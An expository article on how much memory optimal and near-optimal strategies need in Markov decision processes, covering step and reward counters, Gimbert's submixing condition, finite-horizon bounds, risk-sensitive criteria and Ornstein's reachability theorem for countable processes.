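# How much memory optimal and near-optimal strategies need in Markov decision processes

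## Decision processes, strategies and what it means to need memory

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves between states in discrete steps, partly by chance and partly through the choices of a controller. Researchers use MDPs in operations research, finance, control theory, machine learning and formal verification (the mathematical checking of hardware and software). Many of these systems have infinitely many states. For example, a queue can grow to any length, and a counter in a program can hold any whole number. The controller follows a strategy, which may take account of everything that has happened so far or ignore the past. The *strategy complexity* of a goal is the amount and kind of memory the controller needs to achieve it with the highest possible probability, or close to it.

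Optimal and near-optimal strategies often need no memory in finite processes. When there are infinitely many states, the memory they need depends on the goal, and some quite simple goals require an unbounded amount.

### Processes, runs and values

An MDP has a countable set of states, each with transitions to one or more successors. In a *controlled* state, the controller picks the successor. In a *random* state, the successor is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, count chance as half a player, which makes an MDP a "1½-player" game. An MDP without controlled states is a Markov chain. A process is *finitely branching* if every state has finitely many successors, even if there are infinitely many states, and *acyclic* if no run can visit a state twice.

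Older work, especially in gambling theory, uses another format in which the random states are implicit. The controller picks an action in every state, and each action has a distribution over next states. The two formats can be translated into each other, but Mayr and Munday (2022) point out in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* that a process with finitely many actions in each state can still branch infinitely, because a single action may have infinitely many possible outcomes. This matters because some theorems hold only under finite branching.

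The remaining definitions use a ladder example from *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020). The ladder's rungs are controlled states, numbered upwards from 1. On rung i the controller either climbs to rung i+1 or steps off sideways. Suppose that stepping off at rung i leads to a target with probability 1 − 1/2^i and to a dead end otherwise, and that the process then stays there for ever.

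A *run* is an infinite path through the states, such as visiting rungs 1, 2 and 3, stepping sideways, and then staying at the target forever. A *strategy* assigns a successor, or a probability distribution over successors, to every finite history that ends in a controlled state. Given a strategy and a starting state, the probability of each finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities to sets of infinite runs. An *objective* is the set of runs that count as won, and the *value* of a state is the supremum, over all strategies, of the probability of winning from there.

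The objective on the ladder is to reach the target. Stepping off at rung 3 wins with probability 7/8, and stepping off at rung 10 wins with probability 1023/1024. The controller can bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired by climbing higher, so every rung has value 1. Yet no strategy wins with probability 1. A controller who climbs forever never reaches the target, and one who steps off at rung i loses with probability 1/2^i. Choosing the rung at random does not help, since an average of numbers below 1 is below 1.

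An *optimal* strategy attains the value, so the ladder has none. An *ε-optimal* strategy wins with probability at least the value minus ε, and the ladder has one for every ε > 0. For ε = 0.01, the controller can climb when below rung 7 and step off otherwise, which fails with probability at most 1/128. This rule works from every rung, so it is *uniformly* ε-optimal. A strategy that attains a value of 1 wins *almost surely*.

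Optimal strategies may not exist, so each question about memory has two versions: what memory ε-optimal strategies need, and what memory optimal strategies need when they exist. The answers can differ.

### Objectives, with and without rewards

The simplest objectives concern visits to a set of states. *Reachability* requires at least one visit and *safety* requires none. A *Büchi* objective requires infinitely many visits, and a *co-Büchi* objective requires finitely many. *Parity* objectives generalise these last two. Each state is assigned one of finitely many numbers, called colours, and a run wins if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. With the colours 1 and 2 this is a Büchi objective, and with 0 and 1 it is a co-Büchi objective. *Transience* requires that no state is visited infinitely often.

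Other objectives depend on rewards, which are real numbers attached to the transitions. A run yields a sequence of individual rewards (the *point payoff*), their running sums (the *total payoff*) and their running averages (the *mean payoff*). These sequences may not converge, so the objectives use the lim inf or lim sup instead of the limit. The *lim inf* of a sequence is the largest number x such that, for every ε > 0, the sequence eventually stays above x − ε. The *lim sup* is the smallest number x such that, for every ε > 0, the sequence eventually stays below x + ε. For 0, 1, 0, 1, … the lim inf is 0 and the lim sup is 1. Unless stated otherwise, a run wins a payoff objective if the lim inf of the relevant sequence is at least 0.

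The sequence −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, … has lim inf 0. Every term is negative, but the terms eventually stay within any given margin of 0. For a margin of 0.01, this holds from −1/100 onwards. A run with these point rewards therefore wins. This cannot happen with integer rewards, since a negative integer is at most −1. The point payoff objective then only requires that negative rewards occur finitely often, which is a co-Büchi objective. With real rewards, the controller may have to keep bringing negative rewards closer to 0 for ever, and a reward that was good enough early in the run may be too low later.

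For averages, the outcome can depend on whether we take the lim inf or the lim sup. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, give the example of the rewards 1, −2, 4, −8, …, each −2 times the one before. The running averages swing ever more widely, so their lim inf is −∞ and their lim sup is +∞.

Many proofs depend on whether an objective is *shift-invariant*, meaning that adding or removing a finite prefix never changes whether a run wins. Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, point payoff and mean payoff objectives have this property. The total payoff objective does not. A run of zeros wins, but adding a single −1 at the start makes it lose, because the total then stays at −1 forever.

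### Strategies as machines with memory

Measuring memory requires a description of strategies that separates what the controller remembers from what it does. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) uses four components: a set of memory modes, an initial mode, an update function and a next-move function. In a controlled state, the next-move function selects the successor based only on the current state and the current mode, so the controller has no other access to the past. After every transition, whether the controller or chance selected it, the update function computes the new mode from the old mode and that transition.

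Every strategy fits this scheme, because the mode can be the whole history. Limiting the set of modes or the updates gives restricted classes of strategies.

| Class | What the memory holds | How it changes at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless (also positional or stationary) | Nothing: there is one mode | Never |
| Finite memory | One of finitely many modes; k bits give 2^k modes | As the controller likes |
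| Step counter (Markov strategy) | The number of steps taken | Rises by 1 |
| Reward counter | The sum of the rewards so far | Changes by the latest reward |
| Step counter and reward counter | Both numbers | Each by its own fixed rule |
| One-bit Markov | The number of steps and one further bit | The count rises by 1; the controller sets the bit |

Each class has a deterministic form, in which the state and the mode determine the next move, and a randomised form, in which they determine only a distribution over moves. The simplest class is memoryless deterministic (MD) strategies, which always pick the same move at a given controlled state. The ε-optimal rule for the ladder is an MD strategy. With finite memory, the memory update may also be random, and Dantam and Mayr note that this allows strictly more strategies.

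A controller can read a step counter but cannot choose its value, so the counter is not necessarily more useful than finite memory, even though it takes infinitely many values. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) defines the modes of a Markov strategy as the natural numbers and requires every update to go from m to m+1, so this memory cannot store an observation. A reward counter cannot store arbitrary information either, because the controller affects the total only by taking transitions with different rewards.

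As a result, a step counter and one free bit are incomparable. Two small games show this.

In the matching game, a coin toss leads to a state "heads" or a state "tails". Both lead to the same controlled state, where the controller must name the side that came up, and then the next round starts. A run wins if every answer is right. One bit of memory is enough to win with certainty, because the controller can store the result of the toss and repeat it. A step counter doesn't help, because the count on arrival at the controlled state is the same after heads as after tails. With only a step counter, each answer is right with probability 1/2, even if the controller randomises. The chance that the first n answers are all right is therefore 1/2^n, and the probability of winning the infinite game is 0. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022), in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, use a one-round version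 with an opponent in place of the coin to show that avoiding a forbidden pattern of moves can take two memory states.

The timing game is deterministic. The controller repeatedly chooses between moves a and b, and wins by playing b at choices number 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a at all others. This is easy with a step counter, but a controller with only finite memory wins with probability 0, even if it randomises. To win, it must play a exactly 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … times between successive b's. Starting from a given mode, the events "exactly L times a, then b" are mutually exclusive for different L, so at most one of them has a probability above 1/2. A controller with k modes can therefore produce at most k of the required lengths with probability above 1/2. It produces each of the infinitely many others with probability at most 1/2, so the probability of getting them all right is 0.

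Both games have contrived objectives, but the same split appears with the ordinary Büchi objective. Kiefer and colleagues (2019) found that one bit suffices for ε-optimal strategies in every acyclic process, while a step counter does not. In processes with finitely many controlled states, a step counter suffices, while finite memory does not. Kiefer's 2022 lecture *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* lists the classes in the common order of rising complexity: memoryless, finite memory, step counter, and step counter with k bits. However, the step-counter class does not contain the finite-memory class listed before it. Allowing randomisation enlarges a class if the memory stays the same, but memoryless randomised strategies and deterministic finite-memory strategies are also incomparable.

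### Upper and lower bounds

An *upper bound* is a theorem that, for every process of a given type and every ε above 0, a certain class of strategies contains an ε-optimal one. The version for optimal strategies covers only processes that have an optimal strategy. A *lower bound* is a theorem that a class is not enough, and one process in which the whole class fails proves it. Mayr and Munday write Det(SC) for the deterministic strategies with a step counter, and ¬Rand(F) for the statement that randomised strategies with finite memory do not suffice. An upper bound is stronger if it holds with deterministic strategies, and a lower bound is stronger if it also excludes randomised ones.

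To prove a lower bound for ε-optimal strategies, it is enough to find a process where every strategy in the class falls short of the value by at least some fixed amount, say 0.1. In many known examples the gap is much larger. The value is 1, but every strategy in the class wins with probability 0, as is the case for strategies that use only a step counter in the matching game.

If finite memory is not enough for an objective, we cannot identify the least memory it needs, because there is no weakest kind of infinite memory, as Mayr and Munday observe in their paper on point, mean and total payoff. A controller might have access only to the number of digits in the step count. That number still grows without bound but carries far less information than the count itself, and the number of digits in *that* number carries even less. Saying that an objective requires a step counter therefore means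 only that a step counter suffices and that the other classes under comparison, such as finite memory or a reward counter, do not.

### Writing a counter into the state

Most upper bounds for counter strategies rest on a construction that stores the step count in the state instead of in the controller's memory. Given a process M and a starting state, let S(M) be the process whose states are pairs (s, n), where s is a state of M and n is the number of steps taken. A transition from s to s′ in M becomes a transition from (s, n) to (s′, n+1) in S(M), with the same probability and reward.

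A memoryless strategy in S(M) picks a move for every pair (s, n). A controller in M with a step counter can copy it by making the move picked for (s, n) whenever it is in state s after n steps. The runs of the two processes correspond one to one and have the same rewards, so the probability of winning is the same. If the strategy in S(M) uses some memory, such as one bit, the strategy in M uses that memory plus the step counter. Colcombet and colleagues state the principle for any memory structure, saying that a memoryless strategy in the expanded graph is a strategy with that memory in the original one. In the matching game, for example, the controller no longer needs to remember anything if the controlled state is split into a copy for heads and a copy for tails.

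S(M) is always acyclic, since n rises at every step. Any theorem about acyclic processes therefore gives a theorem about all processes, with a step counter added to the memory. However, S(M) is infinite even when M is finite.

With rewards there are two variants, which Mayr and Munday call R(M) and A(M). The states of R(M) are pairs (s, r), where r is the total reward of some path to s. There are only countably many finite paths, so the state space stays countable even when the rewards are real numbers. The reward of each transition in R(M) is the new running total, so the total payoff of M is the point payoff of R(M). The states of A(M) also record the number of steps n, and the reward of each transition is the average r/n. If a run of M has rewards 2, −1 and −4, the matching run of R(M) has rewards 2, 1 and −3, and that of A(M) has rewards 2, 1/2 and −1. An upper bound on the memory needed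 for point payoffs therefore gives upper bounds for total and mean payoffs, after adding the counters that the enlarged states contain.

The construction also helps prove lower bounds. If all paths from the start to each state of a process have the same length, the state determines the step count, and a step counter adds nothing. To prove that finite memory together with a step counter fails, it is therefore enough to show that finite memory alone fails in such a process. For the mean payoff, Mayr and Munday build one version in which the state determines the number of steps and another in which it determines the sum of the rewards.

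### Infinitely many small risks

Most lower bounds use a fact about infinite products. Suppose the controller must survive an endless series of rounds, and let a_n be the probability of losing in round n after surviving all the earlier ones. The probability of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)(1 − a_3)⋯. If every a_n is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + ⋯ is finite.

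The logarithm of the product is minus the sum of the terms −ln(1 − a_n), so the product is positive exactly when this sum is finite. If the risks a_n do not tend to 0, their sum is infinite and the product is 0. If they do tend to 0, the ratio of −ln(1 − a_n) to a_n tends to 1, so the two series either both converge or both diverge. Every risk must be below 1 because one certain loss makes the product 0, however small the other risks are.

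Suppose the risk of losing in round n is either 1/n or 1/n², starting with round 2. Both risks tend to 0, but they lead to different chances of survival. With risk 1/n, the probability of surviving through round N is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 ⋯ (N−1)/N = 1/N. This is 0.001 at round 1,000 and tends to 0, so the controller is certain to lose eventually. With risk 1/n², the probability is (N+1)/(2N), which is 0.5005 at round 1,000 and tends to 1/2, so the controller has an even chance of never losing.

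A late start widens the difference. If the controller can skip to round N, it survives the risks 1/n² forever with probability (N−1)/N, which is 0.99 for N = 100. A late start does not help against the risks 1/n, because the remaining risks still sum to infinity. Some constructions therefore let the controller bypass the early rounds, which raises the value of the process to 1 without helping controllers that are bound to fail.

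Proving a lower bound then requires choosing the probabilities so that a controller can keep the sum of its risks finite if and only if it has a certain piece of information, such as the step count or the result of an earlier random choice.

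## Finite processes: when no memory is needed, and two cases where a counter is

When a process has finitely many states and moves, most standard goals have an optimal strategy that is memoryless and deterministic (MD). Memory helps when the goal includes a deadline or a target for the total reward, because the best move in a state then depends on how much time is left or how much reward is still needed.

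### Discounted reward and the Bellman equation

With discounted reward, the controller maximises the expected value of a run instead of the probability of winning. A run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has value r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* has an example with two states. In state 1, the controller can stay and earn 5, or move to state 2 and earn 10. In state 2, it earns 2 at every step and cannot leave. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9.

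Let v(s) be the value of state s, meaning the most that any strategy can earn from there in expectation. The Bellman equation splits this value into the next reward and everything after it:

v(s) = max over moves a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for move a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the move leads to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. State 2 has only one move, so v(2) = 2 + 0.9 · v(2), which gives v(2) = 20. In state 1, leaving is worth 10 + 0.9 · 20 = 28 and staying is worth 5 + 0.9 · v(1). The solution is v(1) = 50, since 5 + 0.9 · 50 = 50 is more than 28, so the controller should always stay. With γ = 0.5, leaving is worth 12 and staying forever is worth only 10, so the controller should leave at once.

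In both cases an MD strategy is optimal. David Blackwell proved in 1965 that this holds in every finite process. The chapter's proof starts with an arbitrary guess at the values and gets a new guess by putting it into the right-hand side of the equation. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new ones differ by at most γd, because the rewards cancel and neither averaging over successors nor taking a maximum can increase a difference. When this step is repeated, all guesses converge to the same limit, the equation's only solution. In the example, a guess of 0 for both states gives 10, then 14, then 17.6 for state 1, and the distance from the true value falls from 50 to 40, 36 and 32.4.

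Let w be the solution, and in each state let the controller pick a move that attains the maximum. This is an MD strategy. At every step, its expected reward plus γ times the expected w of the next state equals w of the current state. For any other strategy, whatever it remembers, the same sum is at most w of the current state. If we multiply the inequality for step t by γ^t and sum over all steps, every w cancels except the first. The other strategy therefore earns at most w(s) from state s, while the MD strategy earns exactly w(s). *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

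Informally, memory is unnecessary because after two histories that end in the same state, the controller has the same continuations with the same expected rewards. If a strategy does better after one history than after the other, the controller can use the better continuation after both. The argument fails for deadlines and reward targets, because a continuation that wins after one history may lose after another.

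### From discounted reward to the mean payoff

Letting γ tend to 1 extends the result for discounted reward to long-run averages. A finite process has finitely many MD strategies (two in the example), and the discounted reward of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely often, so some MD strategy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. In the example, this is the strategy that always stays, which is optimal for every γ above 5/8.

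Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. By a classical Abelian theorem for series, the lim inf of the running averages is at most the lim inf of these weighted averages as γ tends to 1. Since running averages converge under an MD strategy, it follows that no strategy has a higher expected mean payoff than the MD strategy that is optimal for all γ near 1. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, trace this approach to a 1962 paper by Cyrus Derman. They credit Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1990) with the corresponding result for parity objectives, and describe the proofs for the various payoffs as mostly ad hoc.

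### Gimbert's condition

Gimbert's *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* gives a common reason for the results on mean payoff and parity. Its theorem is about payoff functions, which assign to every run a number whose expected value the controller maximises. An objective is the special case in which winning runs get 1 and losing runs get 0.

A *shuffle* of two infinite sequences u and v cuts each into finite pieces and takes the pieces alternately. A payoff function φ is *submixing* if a shuffle never has a higher payoff than both of the original sequences:

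φ(u₀v₀u₁v₁⋯) ≤ max{ φ(u₀u₁⋯), φ(v₀v₁⋯) }

An objective is submixing if, whenever a shuffle of two sequences wins, at least one of the two wins on its own (*One-Counter Markov Decision Processes*, 2009). Gimbert proved that if a payoff function is shift-invariant and submixing, every finite MDP with that payoff has an optimal MD strategy.

The condition ensures that the controller gains nothing by alternating. Suppose a state has two loops, one earning 1 per step and the other 3. Alternating between them earns an average of 2, less than the 3 from always taking the second loop. But if the goal is to visit two places infinitely often, interleaving two sequences can win even when neither wins alone, and the controller may need memory or randomisation.

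Several standard payoffs satisfy the condition:

- The lim sup of the individual rewards in a shuffle is the larger of the two original lim sups.
- The lim inf of the individual rewards is the smaller of the two original lim infs, so it is also at most the larger.
- For parity, the highest colour that occurs infinitely often in the shuffle is the larger of the two original ones. If it is even, the sequence it came from wins.
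- For the mean payoff with lim sup, each running average of the shuffle is a weighted average of running averages of the two sequences, so it cannot exceed both.

Reachability and safety are not shift-invariant, but we can make the process stay in the target forever once it gets there. Reaching the target then means visiting it infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective, and avoiding it is a co-Büchi objective. Discounted reward is not shift-invariant either, but Gimbert and Kelmendi reduce it to the mean payoff by treating discounting as a chance of stopping. For example, if the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and then repeats its latest reward forever, the expected mean payoff is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward.

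The mean payoff with lim inf is not submixing. A counterexample uses a sequence of alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, each block ten times as long as everything before it, and a second sequence with the 0s and 1s swapped. At the end of each block of 0s the running average is at most 1/11, so both sequences have a lim inf of at most 1/11. Alternating terms from the two sequences gives a sequence whose averages converge to 1/2. MD strategies are still optimal, because under an MD strategy the running averages converge with probability 1. *Pure and Stationary Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Global Preferences* (2016) uses this fact for a similar purpose. An MD strategy that is optimal for the lim sup therefore has a lim inf equal to its lim sup, and no other strategy can do better, since the lim inf never exceeds the lim sup. Gimbert's condition is thus sufficient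 but not necessary.

### The proof by induction on choices

Gimbert's proof is by induction on the number of spare choices, meaning the number of moves beyond the first in each state, summed over all states. If there are none, the controller has only one strategy, and it is MD. Otherwise some state s has at least two moves. We divide these moves into two groups. Let M₀ be the process in which the controller may use only the first group in s, and M₁ the process in which it may use only the second. Both have fewer spare choices than M, so by the induction hypothesis both have optimal MD strategies. Let v₀ and v₁ be the values of s in M₀ and M₁. We need to show that a strategy that starts in s and uses both groups earns no more than the larger of v₀ and v₁.

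Some runs visit s only finitely often. From its last visit to s onward, such a run uses a move from only one group at s. By shift-invariance, only this final part affects the payoff, and its expected payoff is at most v₀ or v₁, depending on the group.

Other runs return to s infinitely often. The visits to s divide such a run into loops. The loops that begin with a move from the first group form one sequence, and the remaining loops form another. If both sequences are infinite, they are runs of M₀ and M₁, and the original run is a shuffle of them.

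With probability 1, a run of M₀ that returns to s infinitely often has a payoff of at most v₀. At each return, the expected payoff given the history is at most v₀, because shift-invariance makes the past irrelevant. By a theorem of Lévy, which Gimbert and Kelmendi use here, this expected payoff converges to the actual payoff with probability 1. Since the run returns to s infinitely often, the limit is also at most v₀. The same holds for M₁ and v₁, and the submixing property then bounds the payoff of the original run by the larger of v₀ and v₁. If one of the sequences is finite, the run eventually uses only one group, and shift-invariance lets us ignore everything before that point.

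Therefore s has the same value in one of the restricted processes, say M₀, as in M. The optimal MD strategy for M₀ is also optimal in M from every state, because the controller can switch to it on reaching s without doing worse.

Gimbert also gives ways to build new payoffs that satisfy the condition. One is to apply an increasing function, such as the function that is 1 for numbers of at least 0 and 0 otherwise. This turns the mean payoff into the objective of having a mean payoff of at least 0. Given a choice between a certain mean payoff of 1 and an even chance of 4 or −1, a controller maximising the expected mean payoff would gamble, while one maximising the probability of meeting the objective would take the certain 1. MD strategies suffice for both goals. Another way is to rank two payoffs. For example, the controller might minimise the frequency of errors and, if errors occur only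 finitely often, maximise peak performance.

*Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (2011) adapts the proof to the long-run ratio of two accumulated quantities, a ratio that can be infinite. By contrast, the payoff in *Discounting the Past* (2021), which gives older rewards less weight than recent ones, is shift-invariant but not submixing, and optimal strategies for it can need unbounded memory even when the process has no randomness. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues note in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) that MD strategies suffice in finite processes for parity and Rabin objectives but not for Streett objectives, which combine several conditions on which states are visited infinitely often.

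### A deadline: the step counter

Reaching a target within a fixed number of steps is not a shift-invariant objective, because an extra step at the start can turn a win into a loss. Suppose the deadline is 3 steps, and the controller enters a state s after 1 or 2 steps, with probability 1/2 each. In s it can choose "slow", which reaches the target with certainty in 2 steps, or "quick", which reaches it in 1 step with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses.

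A controller with a step counter plays slow after 1 step and wins with certainty. After 2 steps it plays quick and wins with probability 0.6, so it wins with probability 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.8 overall. Without memory, always playing slow wins with probability 0.5, and always playing quick wins with probability 0.6. A memoryless strategy that plays slow with probability p wins with probability 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p), which is at most 0.6.

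Backward induction shows that a step counter is enough for every goal of this kind. With no steps left, the value is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. The values with k steps left are computed from those with k − 1 left by taking the best move in each state. That move depends only on the state and the number of steps left. The same method works for the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. In the two-state example with rewards 5, 10 and 2, the best plan for 10 steps is to stay nine times and then leave, which earns 55. The two MD strategies earn 50 and 28.

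### How large the counter must be

A controller that only needs to be within ε of the optimum can often stop counting early. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen prove in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (2012) that log log(1/ε) + n + 1 bits of memory suffice for a process with n states, whatever the deadline. The bound uses base-2 logarithms and assumes that each random state is a fair coin toss between two successors.

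The proof compares the deadline T with 2 · log(1/ε) · 2^n. If T is at least this large, the deadline reduces the value by at most ε, and an optimal MD strategy for reaching the target without a deadline is good enough. If T is smaller, the controller can count every step, which takes about log T bits. For n = 10 states and ε = 1/1024, the threshold is 20,480 steps, and 15 bits are enough to count to it. Reducing ε to about one in a million (1/2^20) only doubles the threshold and adds one bit.

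The bound is optimal up to a constant factor. To show that the term log log(1/ε) is necessary, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen use a process with a fixed number of states. The controller waits at the start, and at each step a coin toss decides whether it moves to a state x. From x it can take a route that always reaches the target in three moves, or a gamble that reaches it in two moves half the time. The sure route is best unless exactly two steps remain. The probability of reaching x with exactly two steps left halves with each extra step of waiting. For deadlines up to roughly log(1/ε) steps, this probability is still large enough that choosing the wrong route then lowers the chance of success by more than ε.

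The controller receives no new information while it waits, so its memory must be in a different mode at every step. If a mode recurred, the memory would cycle, and its mode at the last step would already have occurred at an earlier step, when the other move was right. The controller therefore needs about log(1/ε) modes, or log log(1/ε) bits.

The term n comes from a family of processes with 2i + 4 states. The controller first waits until a coin lands tails i times in a row. It then chooses between a gamble that succeeds with probability 1/2 and a second wait for i tails in a row, which leads to the target. Let k be the number of tosses that gives the second wait a probability of 1/2 of succeeding. Then k is at least 2^(i−2) + i, which is 262,164 for i = 20, when the process has 44 states. If the deadline is about 2k steps, the controller should choose the second wait if the first one ended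 early and the gamble if it ended late. For some fixed ε, a memory that only counts, regardless of the states visited, needs at least k/5 modes to distinguish these cases well enough. The number of bits therefore grows in proportion to the number of states.

Exactly optimal strategies can follow long and irregular patterns. For each prime number p, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen build a component in which the controller must make one move if the number of steps left has remainder 1 when divided by p, and another move otherwise. A process that combines the components for 2, 3, 5 and 7 has 34 states besides the target, and its pattern of optimal moves repeats only every 210 steps. As more primes are added, the period grows at least as fast as 2^(c√(n log n)), where n is the number of states and c is a positive constant. They conjecture that there is always an optimal strategy with a period of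 at most 2^n.

Finding an exactly optimal move is also hard. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that deciding whether a given first move is optimal is EXPTIME-complete if the deadline is written in binary, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

### A target for the total: the reward counter

Now suppose the controller wins if its total reward at the end is at least 3. After one step, it reaches its only decision with a total of 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. It can then take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 3 or 0, each with probability 1/2.

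With a reward counter, the controller takes the sure 1 if it has 2, and wins with certainty. If it has 0, it gambles and wins with probability 1/2. Its overall probability of winning is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.75. Without memory, always taking the sure 1 wins only if the controller arrived with 2, which has probability 0.5. Always gambling wins with probability 0.5 whatever the total on arrival. Any random mixture of the two moves also gives 0.5. A step counter does not help, because the decision always comes after one step.

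A controller maximising the expected total would need no memory. It would always gamble, because the gamble adds 1.5 on average and the sure reward adds 1. The target makes memory necessary because the history determines whether the same extra reward affects the chance of meeting it.

The general solution is to include the amount still missing in the state, just as the states of R(M) contain the running total. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses this method to minimise the probability that the total over a fixed number of steps is at or below a target. Backward induction then gives an optimal deterministic strategy that depends on the state, the missing amount and the step number.

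The controller may need all three. Suppose it still needs 2 and can choose the sure 1 or the gamble at every step. With two steps left, it should take the sure 1 twice and win with certainty, but with one step left it has to gamble.

### Risk-sensitive criteria

The same method applies to criteria that measure risk across the whole range of possible totals. One such criterion is the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α, which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the example with arrival totals 0 and 2, every memoryless strategy has a CVaR of 1 at α = 1/2. For instance, always taking the sure 1 leads to totals of 1 or 3, and the worst half of outcomes are all 1. The strategy with a reward counter ends with 0 in a quarter of cases and with 3 otherwise, so its CVaR is 1.5.

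To see why the running total is enough information, we can write the CVaR as the maximum, over all numbers b, of

b − (1/α) · E[ max(b − total, 0) ]

For a fixed b, the controller must minimise the expected shortfall below b, and the past matters only through the amount still needed to reach b. In the example, the best b is 3, and the expected shortfall is 3 · 1/4 = 0.75, which gives 3 − 2 · 0.75 = 1.5. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this form for processes of fixed length. Once the state includes the missing amount, a deterministic strategy with a step counter is optimal, even among randomised strategies.

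*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with introducing the running total for CVaR. Later work extended it to general utility functions and to spectral risk measures, which weight outcomes by how bad they are. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also adds the accumulated cost to the state to restore backward induction for risk-averse goals with a fixed number of steps.

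With discounting, later rewards are worth less, so the reward needed to make up a given missing amount depends on the time step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) rescales the stored number z to (z + r)/γ after each reward r. This keeps z in the units of current rewards, so the controller needs no separate step counter. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), on spectral risk measures, stores both the accumulated discounted reward and the current discount factor γ^t. Since γ^t determines t, this amounts to a reward counter and a step counter.

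The total so far can also matter when the objective counts only successful runs. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) considers the expected total among runs that reach a goal, and shows that memory can help even in acyclic finite processes. Suppose the controller arrives at a state with a total of 0 or 2, with equal probability, and can then either go to the goal or give up. If it always goes to the goal, the conditional expected total is 1. If it gives up whenever its total is 0, those runs are excluded from the average, which rises to 2.

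A controller that uses *exponential utility*, a common measure of risk, does not need a reward counter. It minimises the expected value of e^(−λR), where R is the total reward and λ > 0 sets its aversion to risk. Rewards already earned only multiply this quantity by a positive constant, so they do not affect which move is best. However, *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) points out that the value function can depend on time even if the process never changes. With discounting, this happens because future rewards shrink, which has the same effect as reducing λ. Suppose λ = 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the controller has to choose once, after t steps, between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. The certain reward is better up to t = 6, and the gamble is better from t = 7 onwards. If the time of the choice is random, the controller needs a step counter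 but not a reward counter.

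## Infinitely many states: objectives that still need no memory

With countably many states, reachability and Transience have MD strategies within ε of the value for every ε > 0, and so do safety and co-Büchi if the process is finitely branching. Optimal strategies may not exist, but if one exists for a Büchi objective, there is also an optimal MD strategy. The proofs for finite processes don't work here because they rely on two facts that fail when there are infinitely many states.

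### What breaks

If every state of a finite process has a positive value for reaching a target, these values have a positive minimum c. An optimal MD strategy then reaches the target with probability at least c from every state, so the run reaches it eventually with probability 1. With infinitely many states, the values can all be positive and still have infimum 0. Kiefer and colleagues give the example of a gambler who wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4 in each round. From a wealth of i, the probability of reaching 0 is (2/3)^i, which is 0.67 for i = 1 and 0.017 for i = 10. Ruin is possible from every state, but a gambler who starts with 1 has a 1/3 chance of avoiding it forever.

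A finite process also has only finitely many MD strategies, so one of them is best. With infinitely many strategies, there may be none that attains the supremum. On the ladder from the first section, for example, every rung has value 1 but no strategy attains it.

The ladder also shows why the Bellman equation method fails. For discounted reward in a finite process, a controller that always preserves the value is optimal. On the ladder, climbing preserves the value, because the next rung also has value 1, while stepping off at rung i lowers it to 1 − 1/2^i. A controller that always preserves the value therefore climbs forever and wins with probability 0. One that steps off at rung 7 wins with probability 127/128.

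If every move preserves the value, the value of the starting state equals the probability of reaching the target within n steps plus the contribution of the runs still under way. That contribution is the probability that a run is still under way times the average value of the current states of such runs. With discounting, it is multiplied by γ^n and tends to 0. On the ladder, it stays at 1 for every n. A strategy for reachability must therefore give up some value, and the difficulty is keeping the total loss small from every starting state.

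### Ornstein's theorem for reachability

Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, solved this problem by proving that for every countable process and every ε > 0, a single MD strategy is ε-optimal for reachability from all states at once. Ornstein's original version is stronger and guarantees a probability of at least (1 − ε) times the value. The difference matters when values are small. If a state has value 0.03 and ε is 0.05, a strategy that never wins from that state is still ε-optimal, while the stronger version requires a winning probability of at least 0.0285.

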